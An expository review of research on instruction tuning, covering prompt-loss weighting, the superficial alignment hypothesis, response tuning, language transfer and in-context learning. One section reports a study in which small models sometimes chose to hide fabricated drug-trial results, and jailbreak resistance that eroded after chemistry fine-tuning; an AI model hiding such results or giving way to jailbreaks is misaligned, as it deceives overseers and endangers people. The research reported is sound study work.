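In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) varied the response weight as well as the prompt weight, which they called weighted instruction tuning. They set each weight to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 but never set both to 0, which gives 35 settings. At each setting, they trained five base models of one to eight billion parameters on each of three datasets (LIMA, a cleaned version of Alpaca, and 150,000 examples from the Tülu 2 collection), for a total of 525 models.

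They averaged each model's scores over five benchmarks. MMLU and BBH test knowledge and reasoning, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench test conversation, and IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. For every model and dataset pair, some other setting beat the conventional loss, with an average relative gain of 6.55%. The gains ranged from 0.45% to 20.25%, with a median of about 2.6%. The largest was for Mistral 7B on the cleaned Alpaca data, with a prompt weight of 0.6 and a response weight of 0.4.

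A developer will probably gain less than 6.55%, because the researchers picked the best of 35 settings and calculated its gain using the same benchmark scores. If the weights made no difference and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1%, the best of 35 would still beat the conventional setting by about 2% on average.

The 1.57% gain for Mistral 7B on Tülu 2 can't have come from prompt tokens, because the best prompt weight was zero. The best response weight was below 1, so the loss was the conventional loss multiplied by a constant. Adam, the usual optimiser for this kind of training, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels such a constant. If the training run used Adam, the gain is mostly noise.

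Chatterjee and colleagues also looked at each benchmark separately, which gives 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. A non-zero prompt weight was best in 43 of them, which they take as a strong sign that ignoring prompt tokens is suboptimal. But 30 of the 35 settings have a non-zero prompt weight, so choosing at random would give about 64 such cases. A prompt weight of zero was best in the other 32, about three times as often as chance would predict. The ranges they recommend, 0 to 0.5 for prompts and 0.5 to 1 for responses, include the conventional loss.

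However, the largest gains seem unlikely to be due to chance. Six of the 15 were above 10%, including all three for Llama 3 8B. Some of the conventionally trained models may have been poor baselines, since the researchers took their learning rates from earlier work and kept them fixed for all the weights. Tuning the learning rate separately for the masked loss would show whether the gains remain.

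Their follow-up experiment gives a fairer estimate. They trained all 525 models further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The loss weights that had been best before this stage gave an average gain of 2.44% after it. Picking the best weights again afterwards gave 8.01%, but that average includes a 29.23% gain for Llama 3 8B on LIMA, much of which arose because DPO had cut the conventionally tuned model's score from 45.48 to 28.94.

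Chatterjee and colleagues also tested how much the models' behaviour changed when 5,000 prompts from the cleaned Alpaca data were misspelled, reworded or reformatted but kept their meaning. The conventional loss gave the least sensitive model in only one of 15 cases, and models trained with it were often more sensitive than the base model. Lower response weights consistently reduced sensitivity. Low sensitivity isn't always good, though, because a model that ignores its instructions will also be stable when the wording changes. The researchers therefore recommend a moderate response weight as a compromise between robustness and benchmark performance.

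Training on the prompts alone, with a response weight of zero, also improved some scores. Models trained on Tülu 2 prompts scored higher than their base versions on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. With the two smaller datasets, scores improved mainly on IFEval. The loss excluded the responses, so learning to predict prompts can by itself improve some instruction-following.

### The overfitting explanation

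All three groups suggest that prompt loss reduces overfitting, where a model fits its training examples in ways that don't carry over to new ones. If a dataset's answers are only a few words long, a model can quickly learn to reproduce them. Predicting the prompts as well gives the model a lot more varied text to fit and may limit how far it specialises in those answers.

Shi and colleagues trained models on LIMA with and without prompt loss, then compared their average loss on response tokens alone. Prompt loss raised the average from 1.37 to 1.45 on LIMA's training examples but lowered it from 1.32 to 1.17 on examples from Tülu 2, which were new to the models. Reduced overfitting should produce this pattern. But the AlpacaEval win rate of these same models stayed flat, so better prediction of new responses didn't lead the judge to prefer the models' own answers.

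Prompt loss also reduced the overlap with training answers on all seven datasets. Datasets with larger reductions mostly had larger gains on AlpacaEval, but Alpagasus Dolly 9k is again an exception, with the largest gain and one of the smallest reductions.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko's results suggest that overfitting to the answers can't be the whole explanation. Their models reproduced most of the short training answers at every prompt weight from 0 to about 0.1, and overlap fell only above that. The multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks peaked between 0.01 and 0.1, so reduced memorisation can't account for the gains there. In roughly this range, the trained parameters stayed closer to their pretrained values, which might have preserved abilities from pretraining. Above 0.1 they moved further away. The researchers therefore propose that small prompt weights help by preserving the pretrained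 parameters and large ones by reducing overfitting. They found no support for OpenAI's claim about stability, because the training loss fluctuated more at small non-zero prompt weights than with the mask.

If reduced overfitting is the cause, other ways of limiting it might work as well. Huerta-Enochian and Ko tried four, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights. For LLaMA 2, a fractional prompt weight did best on their rescaled scores, with 0.894 against at most 0.837 for the alternatives. It had no advantage on the plain average of the benchmarks, with 0.537 against 0.541 for dropout. Their conclusion that other methods can't easily replace prompt loss therefore depends on the rescaling.

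Shi and colleagues tried a KL penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of the base model. On Alpagasus Dolly 9k, a strong penalty raised the average score on traditional tasks from 45.54 to 49.31, but the model kept its old abilities because it had hardly learned to answer requests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with GPT-4's, fell from 2.28% to 0.04%.

Chatterjee and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that getting worse at predicting prompts may make a model worse at understanding them. After conventional tuning, three of their models gave lower probabilities to the prompts in Tülu 2 than their base versions did. With the best loss weights, the probabilities rose for Gemma and Llama. Naous and colleagues found the opposite change in Meta's own tuned Llama 3 8B, which predicted real users' messages much better than the base version.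 Both results can be right, because the tuning data and message formats differed. Neither result shows that better prediction of a prompt leads to a better response.

### What the benchmarks test

Most of these benchmarks present new questions in familiar formats. MMLU and ARC are multiple-choice, and AlpacaEval consists of 805 single requests. MT-Bench has follow-up questions, but Chatterjee and colleagues scored only 160 responses across its 80 conversations, an average of two turns each. This is a mild shift from the tuning data. A better score shows that the model handles new tasks of these kinds better, but it is weak evidence of how the model would behave after fifty turns or with a prompt full of tool output.

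Translation is a somewhat larger shift, because the tuning data are mostly in English. Huerta-Enochian and Ko tested translation between English and three other languages and found no clear relationship between the scores and the prompt weight, though the scores were noisy. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the multilingual score fell on six of the seven datasets when prompt tokens counted in the loss. This is hard to interpret because the score combines accuracy on one test with translation edit rate on others. Edit rate measures error, so lower should be better, and the paper doesn't mention reversing it.

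Using language models as judges adds uncertainty too. GPT-4 is known to rate long answers higher, which could favour any method that stops a model from being too brief. Shi and colleagues found that models trained with prompt loss on samples of Tülu 2 won more comparisons even though their answers were about as long. Huerta-Enochian and Ko did see longer answers at higher prompt weights, but the win rate rose more steadily than the length did. Their judge, Mixtral, agreed with human raters 64.9% of the time.

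None of the three papers runs the test that matters most for out-of-distribution behaviour, which is to train models on the same data with different prompt-loss weights and then change one feature of the prompt at a time, such as its language or the number of earlier turns. The test would also need several training runs per setting to measure how much results vary between runs. Huerta-Enochian and Ko couldn't measure this because they used a single random seed.

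### Newer and larger models

Shi and colleagues repeated their comparison on Llama 2 13B, the largest model in these experiments, and again found an advantage for prompt loss. No one appears to have published a replication on models near the size of today's commercial ones. A larger model might memorise short answers even faster, which would make prompt loss more useful, or it might already generalise well enough that the prompt loss weight hardly matters.

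According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (jianyuh, 2025), a summary of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), counting only assistant tokens in the loss brought small but consistent gains for SmolLM3, a more recent small model, particularly on IFEval. This seems to conflict with the results of Chatterjee and colleagues, in which the best prompt weight for IFEval averaged 0.48, the highest of the five benchmarks. The summary gives no figures, so it is hard to say how serious the conflict is.

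Developers still commonly mask prompt tokens in 2026. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a model, one trained on every assistant turn and one trained only on the final turn and its reasoning. Both leave user messages out of the loss. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports the same choice for a fine-tuning run on 256 GPUs. This shows that masking works well enough at that scale, but neither developer reports comparing it with training on prompt tokens.

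Diffusion language models don't write text strictly from left to right. Training hides random tokens, and the model predicts them from the visible text on both sides. Researchers also call this masking, but here the masked tokens are the ones that count in the loss. Fine-tuning usually hides only response tokens. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the model therefore never practises filling in a prompt, even though its architecture would allow it.

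Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, instead hid tokens throughout the prompt and response, the diffusion counterpart of full-sequence training. They fine-tuned iLLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model, for 12 passes over 25 billion tokens of instruction data. It scored 14.5 points higher than its predecessor, LLaDA, on the mathematics benchmark MATH and 16.5 points higher on the programming benchmark HumanEval. Hiding prompt tokens may have contributed little to these gains, because iLLaDA was also pretrained on about five times as much text, and Nie and colleagues did not train a version that hid only response tokens.

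## How much of the behaviour was already in the pretrained model

The tuning loss constrains a model only on the prompts in the tuning data, so its behaviour on other prompts depends heavily on what it learned in pretraining. *LIMA* (2023) proposes a strong version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment (training it to act as a helpful assistant) teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning. The paper's dataset, also called LIMA, therefore has only about 1,000 examples, with varied prompts and answers in a consistent style.

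The hypothesis would be wrong if tuning regularly gave models abilities that no prompt could bring out of the base model, or if models could not follow instructions without being trained on instructions paired with answers. Success with a small dataset is weaker evidence because, as *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues, it shows only that light methods work to some degree, not how much of alignment is superficial.

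*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to measure how much of a behaviour is already in the pretrained model. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance, and restates the hypothesis as the claim that access to a pretrained model makes this program much shorter. In experiments on mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pretrained models to perform well. But when checkpoints from different stages of training were compared, strong performance after pretraining often needed a program of megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training cut this to less than a kilobyte. An ability that takes a gigabyte of extra information to bring out is hardly "already there" in the ordinary sense, so post-training seems to contribute a good deal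 to performance on some tasks.

### Training on responses alone

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model needs to see instructions during tuning in order to follow them. The researchers replaced every instruction in the LIMA data with an empty string and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B on the responses. Standard instruction tuning teaches $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a response given its instruction. Their method, response tuning, teaches only $p(y)$, so it can't show the model which response belongs to which instruction.

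The researchers then gave the models ordinary instructions and had a language model judge their answers against those of a conventionally tuned model. The response-tuned Llama won 43.3% of its comparisons, and its base model won 2.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. Hewitt writes in a blog post, also called *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, that he expected a "nonsense model" and ran the experiment just to make sure it wouldn't work.

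Response tuning probably works because a base model can already match answers to instructions. Base Llama gave the right response a higher probability than a response written for a different instruction 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. The base model doesn't answer in practice because it gives other continuations an even higher probability. Response tuning makes answers in general more likely, and the instruction in the prompt then determines which answer is most likely.

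Two simpler explanations don't hold up. Slightly under 10% of LIMA responses begin by restating the instruction, which could have let the model learn the connection between instructions and responses anyway, but removing most of these restatements left OLMo's win rate at 43.3%. Replacing the role names in the chat template with meaningless letters left Llama's at 41.8%.

Instruction data in the pretraining corpus is harder to rule out. Llama 2's developers may have included some on purpose, but OLMo's developers did not, and the two models' results were similar. OLMo's training text presumably still contained many questions with answers, but that is consistent with the hypothesis that models learn from such text. Deliberately added instruction data is a problem because the model has then already had some of its tuning. Hewitt and colleagues observe that adding it is becoming common, so the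 same experiment on a newer base model would provide weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran a similar test on four newer models with responses from three datasets. Human raters accepted about 90% of the answers from the response-tuned Gemma 2 9B and rejected 94% of those from the untuned version. For Llama 3.1 8B with LIMA data, raters also compared response tuning with conventional tuning. They called 82% of the comparisons ties, preferred the conventional model in 13% and the response-tuned one in 5%. GPT-4 preferred the response-tuned model 40% of the time on the same dataset, but it had to pick a winner, so this result is compatible with people seeing little difference. When the conventional model won, the researchers found that its answer often had a more suitable format, so the paired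 instructions may mainly teach a model when to use which format.

An and colleagues also tuned models on 1,000 ordinary responses mixed with 100 to 500 refusals, leaving out the harmful requests that had prompted the refusals. These models refused harmful requests nearly as often as models trained on requests paired with refusals, although they needed more examples. They were no more likely to refuse harmless requests. Each refusal explained which policy the request would break, so the responses did describe what to refuse, but the models still had to recognise such requests without having seen any in tuning.

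Tuning did not add much knowledge either. The untuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B scored higher than both tuned versions on five of six benchmarks, which included MMLU and GSM8K.

### Why a model tuned on poems writes recipes

Response tuning still shows a model what good answers look like. Hewitt and colleagues removed this too, by training each model on a single narrow task. The poetry data, for example, had 571 prompts of the form "Write a poem called X", each followed by the poem. The table shows how often each model's responses to general instructions beat those of the model with conventional LIMA tuning.

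| Tuning | Llama 2 7B win rate | OLMo 7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses alone | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Tuning on four of the five narrow tasks made the models much better at following general instructions. When asked how the US states got their names, the recipe-tuned Llama gave a fairly coherent answer, though it began with a hyphen, as all its training recipes did. A model tuned only on poems will also write a recipe when asked.

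Hewitt and colleagues aren't sure why, but their ranking test suggests an explanation. In an example with invented numbers, a base model asked for a tiramisu recipe gives 90% of its probability to text that isn't an answer, 9.9% to recipes and 0.1% to poems. Training on poems teaches the model both to answer after the assistant marker and to answer in verse. Suppose it divides the probability of non-answers by 100 and multiplies that of poems by ten. After rescaling to a total of 100%, recipes have 84% and poems about 8%. The preference for verse did carry over to the new prompt, but recipes started out 99 times as likely as poems, so they remained more likely after the tenfold increase.

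The same reasoning may explain the failure with chess. Chess games open with one of a few moves, so nearly every training example makes the same first tokens more likely. A model trained on them can learn to begin with a chess move whatever the prompt, and the chess-tuned models answered almost everything with a game. Hewitt and colleagues also suspect the predictable openings are partly responsible.

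How far the narrow style spreads depends on the prompt. The mathematics-tuned model used its training notation on instructions that closely resembled the training problems. On most others, the only trace of the training data was an ending of four hash signs and a number. Developers who tune a model for one task therefore can't assume it will do only that task. The researchers recommend testing such a model as if it were a general chatbot.

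### Three rules in place of training

If so many kinds of training produce instruction following, the necessary change may be simple. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that a base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in a tuned model's answers, but this doesn't show that the remaining changes are simple. A weak chess engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, and finding the other 5% of moves would still take a strong player.

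Hewitt and colleagues therefore wrote an adjustment by hand. For each possible next token $w$ after the text $x$, their rules add up to a score $r(w, x)$, which changes the base model's probability as follows:

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,x)}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. There are three rules:

- The score of the token that ends the response rises steadily from 0 to 15 over the first 250 tokens. At token 50 it is 3, which makes ending about 20 times more likely relative to other tokens.
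- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score everywhere. The opening angle bracket, for example, gets −4, because base models tend to repeat the template's markers. Words such as "I" and "should", which often begin an unnecessary refusal, also get negative scores.
- Any token that the response has already used gets −1.5, which cuts its relative probability to about a fifth.

With these rules and no training, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its conventionally tuned version, about the same as after tuning on the best narrow task. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the first rule, 16.3% without the second and 14.3% without the third. None of the rules refers to what the instruction asks for, so the connection between request and answer must have come from the base model.

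However, the paper prints three of the answers, picked without selecting for quality, and the researchers consider only one really good. They also tuned the scores by hand on a validation set, and Hewitt doubts that narrow training teaches a model these particular rules. The comparison model, Llama 2 7B with conventional LIMA tuning, was also weak, having won only a third of its comparisons in Shi and colleagues' experiments. These experiments show that a base model needs little change to start answering requests, but they provide little evidence about what it takes to answer them well.

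### Base models with examples against tuned models

If tuning mostly selects existing abilities, a base model with worked examples in its prompt should do well on the tasks its tuned version does well on. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tested this in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* by tuning 90 models, most importantly versions of Llama 2 13B. Their standard tuning set had 20,000 examples from 37 of the tasks in the FLAN collection. The table gives accuracy on some of their 21 test tasks, averaged over three tuning runs.

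| Task | Chance | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in tuning data) | 33 | 33.88 | 37.04 | 80.73 |
| MNLI (in tuning data) | 33 | 32.12 | 41.53 | 73.92 |
| BoolQ (in tuning data) | 50 | 41.84 | 65.13 | 82.30 |
| SocialIQA (new) | 33 | 36.93 | 63.71 | 61.13 |
| Logical deduction (new) | 20 | 18.86 | 28.70 | 26.64 |
| Tracking shuffled objects (new) | 14 | 14.62 | 14.00 | 13.19 |

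The researchers report a significant correlation between the performance of the tuned model and that of the base model with examples. Their scores give a rank correlation of about 0.68. The correlation is about 0.70 for the 14 tasks with a fixed set of answers, after subtracting the chance score for each, so it does not come only from mixing translation scores with accuracy figures. On all six tasks unlike anything in the tuning data, the base model with examples scored slightly higher than the tuned model. Those tasks gave no sign that tuning had added a new ability, and neither model could track shuffled objects.

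But on SNLI and MNLI, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, the tuned model scored 30 to 45 points higher than the base model given examples. Some of the gain came from related tasks. In a separate experiment, tuning on text-generation tasks alone gave 37.59% on MNLI. Tuning on a wider mix with no tasks of MNLI's type gave 51.20%, and adding MNLI itself gave 64.80%. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found the same trend on other tasks, but it wasn't statistically significant. Their scores don't show whether tuning taught the skill or a handful of examples was a poor way to bring it out of the base model.

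The correlation also doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that pretraining data determined the limit. Two models of the same size and design will often do poorly on the same tasks, whatever text they were trained on. A single pass over 20,000 examples is also a small amount of tuning. Experiments with lightly tuned models of 7 and 13 billion parameters are too narrow to support the paper's further claim that fears of models solving tasks well beyond their training data are overstated.

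### Tuning in English, testing in other languages

Languages are useful to compare because pretraining text contains far more of some than of others. InstructGPT's story in French was one example of transfer from mostly English tuning. *IKS-Instruct* (2026), which presents a dataset on Indian knowledge systems, summarises two earlier studies of such transfer. Muennighoff and colleagues found that English instruction data transfer well to other languages in multilingual models, although data in the test language work better. Chirkova and Nikoulina found substantial transfer from English when tuning settings were chosen carefully, but gaps remained for languages whose structure differs greatly from that of English. Many of these languages are probably also scarce in pretraining data, so either the scarcity or the difference in structure could explain the gaps.

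Snegha A, Sayambhu Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation*, tested transfer from English to more than 35 languages in models of 1 to 24 billion parameters. One of their methods, prefix tuning, leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small set of vectors that the model processes before the prompt. Prefix tuning brought consistent improvements with just 1.23 million trained parameters. That few parameters, trained on English, can hardly contain much about dozens of other languages, so the model must have learned those languages in pretraining.

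More tuning in English can make transfer to other languages worse. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) tuned a model on English hate-speech tasks and tested it on other languages. Training on all the data lowered its classification performance below that of the untuned model, while a version trained on 1,000 examples from each dataset transferred better. The test prompts kept their English instructions and changed only the text to classify and details such as class names, so the shift was milder than a request written wholly in another language. Some of the benefit of tuning came from correcting a simple mistake. When given toxic text to rewrite, the untuned model often translated it into English without being asked.

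Bigoulaeva and colleagues translated whole prompts into Scottish Gaelic, which is rare on the web. Both the base model with examples and the tuned model performed poorly.

If the hypothesis is right, tuned behaviour should carry over to a new kind of prompt only when pretraining has linked such prompts to suitable responses. The language results mostly fit this. But extended English tuning was harmful, which suggests that a link from pretraining isn't enough, because further training can weaken it or stop the model from using it.

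### Functions that pretraining did not contain

A stricter test requires control over the pretraining data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on only mathematical functions in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* Each prompt listed example inputs, each made up of 20 numbers, with their outputs, and the model had to predict the output for one more input. One model was trained only on linear functions, another on quadratic functions, and a third on functions from a small neural network.

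Each model could learn a new function of its own type from the prompt with almost no error. Given a function of another type, it did about as well as the best function of its own type that gradient descent could fit to the examples. This can severely limit a model trained on linear functions. If inputs are spread evenly around zero, the best line through the origin for $y = x^2$ is flat, so more examples don't help. The linear and quadratic models also made unusually large errors with exactly 20 examples. Ordinary linear regression does the same when it has as many examples as unknowns, so the models were probably still doing a kind of regression, even though it didn't suit the data.

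Language models can learn from examples to label film reviews "foo" and "bar" instead of "positive" and "negative", which looks like learning a new task. Wang and colleagues built a numerical version of this, in which a model had to apply a linear rule and then look up the matching label in the prompt. Unfamiliar labels were a much smaller obstacle than an unfamiliar rule. After training on a wide enough range of labels, a model could handle labels it had never seen, but it failed when the researchers replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one, even though the correct label was in the prompt.

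They found a similar limit in Llama 3 8B. They sorted words into ten classes by applying a random linear rule to the model's internal word vectors. Llama's accuracy was close to the 10% expected by chance, but it did much better on words that had already appeared in the prompt with their labels. The rule is very hard to infer, since each word vector has 4,096 entries and the rule has a separate weight for each entry and class. A person would probably fail too, but a GPT-2 model trained on this task learned it.

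That last result limits what the experiments can show about tuning. Wang and colleagues worked with pretrained models and prompts, and found that examples in a prompt can't easily teach a model a rule it didn't learn in pretraining. Training the weights can, so instruction tuning could add a new rule with enough examples of it in the tuning data. The experiments are better evidence about how models respond to kinds of prompts that neither pretraining nor tuning covered.

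### Putting the desired behaviour into pretraining

Researchers can also test the prediction by adding the missing link to the pretraining data. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did this for an assistant's values in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution, a set of guidelines on how the assistant should judge and act. Another language model then wrote first-person comments applying the constitution to about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training text. Each followed the same special marker that would later open the assistant's replies.

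The researchers pretrained models of three billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They included the comments throughout pretraining for one model, only in the final stage for another, and not at all for a third. They then gave all three the same fine-tuning on 300,000 single exchanges, with answers written in the voice of the same assistant.

The main test used moral dilemmas that no training stage had targeted. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The model given the comments throughout chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without them, and 19 points less often than the model given them late. For models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, these gaps were only about 2 and 4 points.

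The researchers attribute the difference between early and late comments to timing, but the two models also had different loss masks. The early model trained on each document together with its comment. The late model trained first on the documents, then on the documents with comments, with only the comments counted in the loss during the second stage. In a smaller experiment, leaving harmful documents out of the loss removed most of the benefit on questions about the constitution. The mask, as well as the delay, may therefore have worsened the late model's results.

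To trace a behaviour to pretraining more directly, Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model without comments never cited the missing article. The model that had seen comments throughout pretraining still cited it at 21% of its usual rate on average, so it must have learned these citations in pretraining and carried them over into its assistant role. But pretraining alone was a weak substitute for the fine-tuning examples, since most of the citations disappeared without them.

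Most of the benefit on the dilemmas disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the source datasets' original answers, which were written in a different voice. Pretraining had supplied the values, but fine-tuning had to connect them to the assistant, the model's default persona.

But for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model, comments in the final stage alone worked at least as well as comments throughout. The resistance was also easy to lose. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples kept the rate at about 2%. All the models got worse on the dilemmas after the chemistry training, but the early models kept their lead.

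Minder and colleagues tried only supervised fine-tuning on single exchanges, so their results don't justify their strong claim that post-training can't install values a model didn't learn in pretraining. They also measured the models' choices by the probabilities of the listed options, since small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely. The researchers note that developers now run reinforcement learning with as much computing power as pretraining, and whether the early values would survive it is an open question.

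## How tuning changes a model's response to examples and viewpoints in the prompt

Pretraining gives a model strong associations, such as the one between an enthusiastic film review and the word "positive". A prompt can contradict these associations. For example, it might contain 32 reviews, with every enthusiastic one labelled "negative" and every hostile one labelled "positive", followed by an unlabelled enthusiastic review. A model that learns from the examples will label the new review "negative", while a model that relies on the usual meaning of the words will label it "positive".

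In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this flipped-label test on six classification tasks, with 16 examples of each class in the prompt. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the flipped examples should score well below 50%. Google's base model PaLM fell as low as 31%. Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, did not fall below chance at any of its three sizes, even when every example's label was flipped.

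Tuning made the model worse at giving a familiar label a new meaning, but better at learning an arbitrary label from examples. When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", the eight-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the base model of the same size and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter base model.

The tuning data may explain this. They included prompts with worked examples, but the labels in those examples had their usual meanings. A model could answer such a prompt by learning from the examples or by relying on what it already knew about a word like "positive", and the loss would be the same. Nothing in the data trained the model to follow the examples when they conflicted with the labels' usual meanings.

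Tuning doesn't always have this effect. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a tuned model from the InstructGPT series, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, a larger drop than PaLM's. Wei and colleagues didn't compare it with GPT-3 because they couldn't establish that tuning was the only difference between the two models. Which answer a user would want is also debatable. Someone who labels 16 positive reviews "negative" may have made a mistake, and a model that ignores the labels could be more useful than one that follows them.

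Later tests have given conflicting results on whether small models can learn flipped labels from examples. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave flipped examples to eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, and none learned the reversed meanings. When the models' answers moved towards the flipped labels, they became less accurate but not consistently reversed. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models, including two of about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks that test understanding of a given text. That study measured how much models improved with more examples, and a model can improve a good deal before it reliably reverses a label.

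Familiar wording in other parts of the prompt also helps tuned models. When Bigoulaeva and colleagues replaced the descriptive tags on the parts of each task with generic ones, both base and tuned models performed worse.

### Symbol tuning

If ordinary labels let a model ignore the examples, removing those labels from the training data should force it to use the examples. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 classification datasets with the instructions removed. They replaced each label with a random integer, string of characters or unrelated word, drawn from about 30,000 symbols. Each prompt had 2 to 10 examples per class, and the model had to work out from them what each symbol stood for.

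They tested the models on 11 datasets that neither round of tuning had used, with new symbols and four examples per class. The table gives average accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model | Instructions and familiar labels | Instructions and symbols | Symbols alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
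| Flan-PaLM 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Symbol tuning helped most when the labels had no useful meaning, but it also helped with tasks unlike its training data. On puzzles that required inferring a rule for changing a list of numbers, such as deleting the last one, the smallest model gained 18.2 points and the largest 3.6. But the smallest model lost 6 to 7 points when the labels were familiar. Wei and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted in a way that overrode its prior knowledge.

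In the flipped-label test, the labels used for scoring were also flipped, so a higher score means that the model followed the examples. After symbol tuning, accuracy rose by 26.5 points for the smallest model and by about 34 for the two larger ones, although the tuning had included no flipped labels. This returned the models to at least the level of base PaLM, but on average they still did no better than guessing. Symbol tuning therefore mostly stopped the models from applying the labels' usual meanings, and only sometimes got them to adopt the reversed ones.

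Symbol tuning took only 1,000 to 4,000 training steps, but this doesn't prove that the ability had survived instruction tuning in a hidden form, since training on so many examples could have taught it again. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found a similar benefit on a navigation puzzle where the model had to answer "No" for yes and "Yes" for no. Examples in the prompt alone worked very badly, and fine-tuning on prompts that contained examples worked much better. In that case, though, the training data included the reversed answers.

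### Drawing out a skill and overriding a default

Examples in a prompt can show a model which task to do, or give it information it doesn't have. When a base model sees three translated sentences before a fourth, the examples mainly show it that the task is translation, which it can already do. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this capability elicitation. If the examples are emails by one person and the model has to write the next in the same style, they show it how that person writes. The model must then write a different email from the one it would otherwise have written, and the paper calls its capacity to do so in-context steerability.

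To measure steerability, the researchers collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. In many of them, a model must predict one person's answers to survey questions or ratings of chatbot replies from some of that person's earlier ones. In others, it must continue a series of random draws or a collection of poems. The researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried the tuned versions with three prompt formats and kept the best result, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain a poor score.

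| Measure | Comparisons | Worse after tuning | No significant difference | Better after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on steerability tasks | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Loss on free-text steerability tasks | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Accuracy on general capability tests | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

(In the first and last rows, the published counts add up to one less than the row's total.) Two of the seven gains were on predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, a task close to what developers tune models for. On the capability tests, which used the same procedure with worked examples in the prompt, tuning mostly helped or made no difference.

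Many of the drops in accuracy were small. When Gemma had to predict one person's answers to the World Values Survey, its accuracy was 42.1% before tuning and 40.4% after. But its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10 nats, which means that the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to less than 2%. The tuned model was far too confident when it was wrong. A user who only reads the top answer might hardly notice this, but it would badly distort a simulation of a population.

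The scores are also averages over prompts with different numbers of examples, so they can't show whether a tuned model with a lower score learns less from each example or starts from a worse guess and learns just as fast. Comparing accuracy after the first example with accuracy after the twentieth would distinguish the two.

### Training on many outputs from one source

Sorensen and colleagues then designed a training method to preserve steerability. Ordinary instruction tuning pairs a prompt with one response. In spectrum tuning, each training sequence has a description $z$ of a source, such as a person answering a survey, followed by many inputs $x_k$ and outputs $y_k$ from that source in random order. The loss counts every output and nothing else:

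$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(y_k \mid z, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{k-1}, y_{k-1}, x_k)$$

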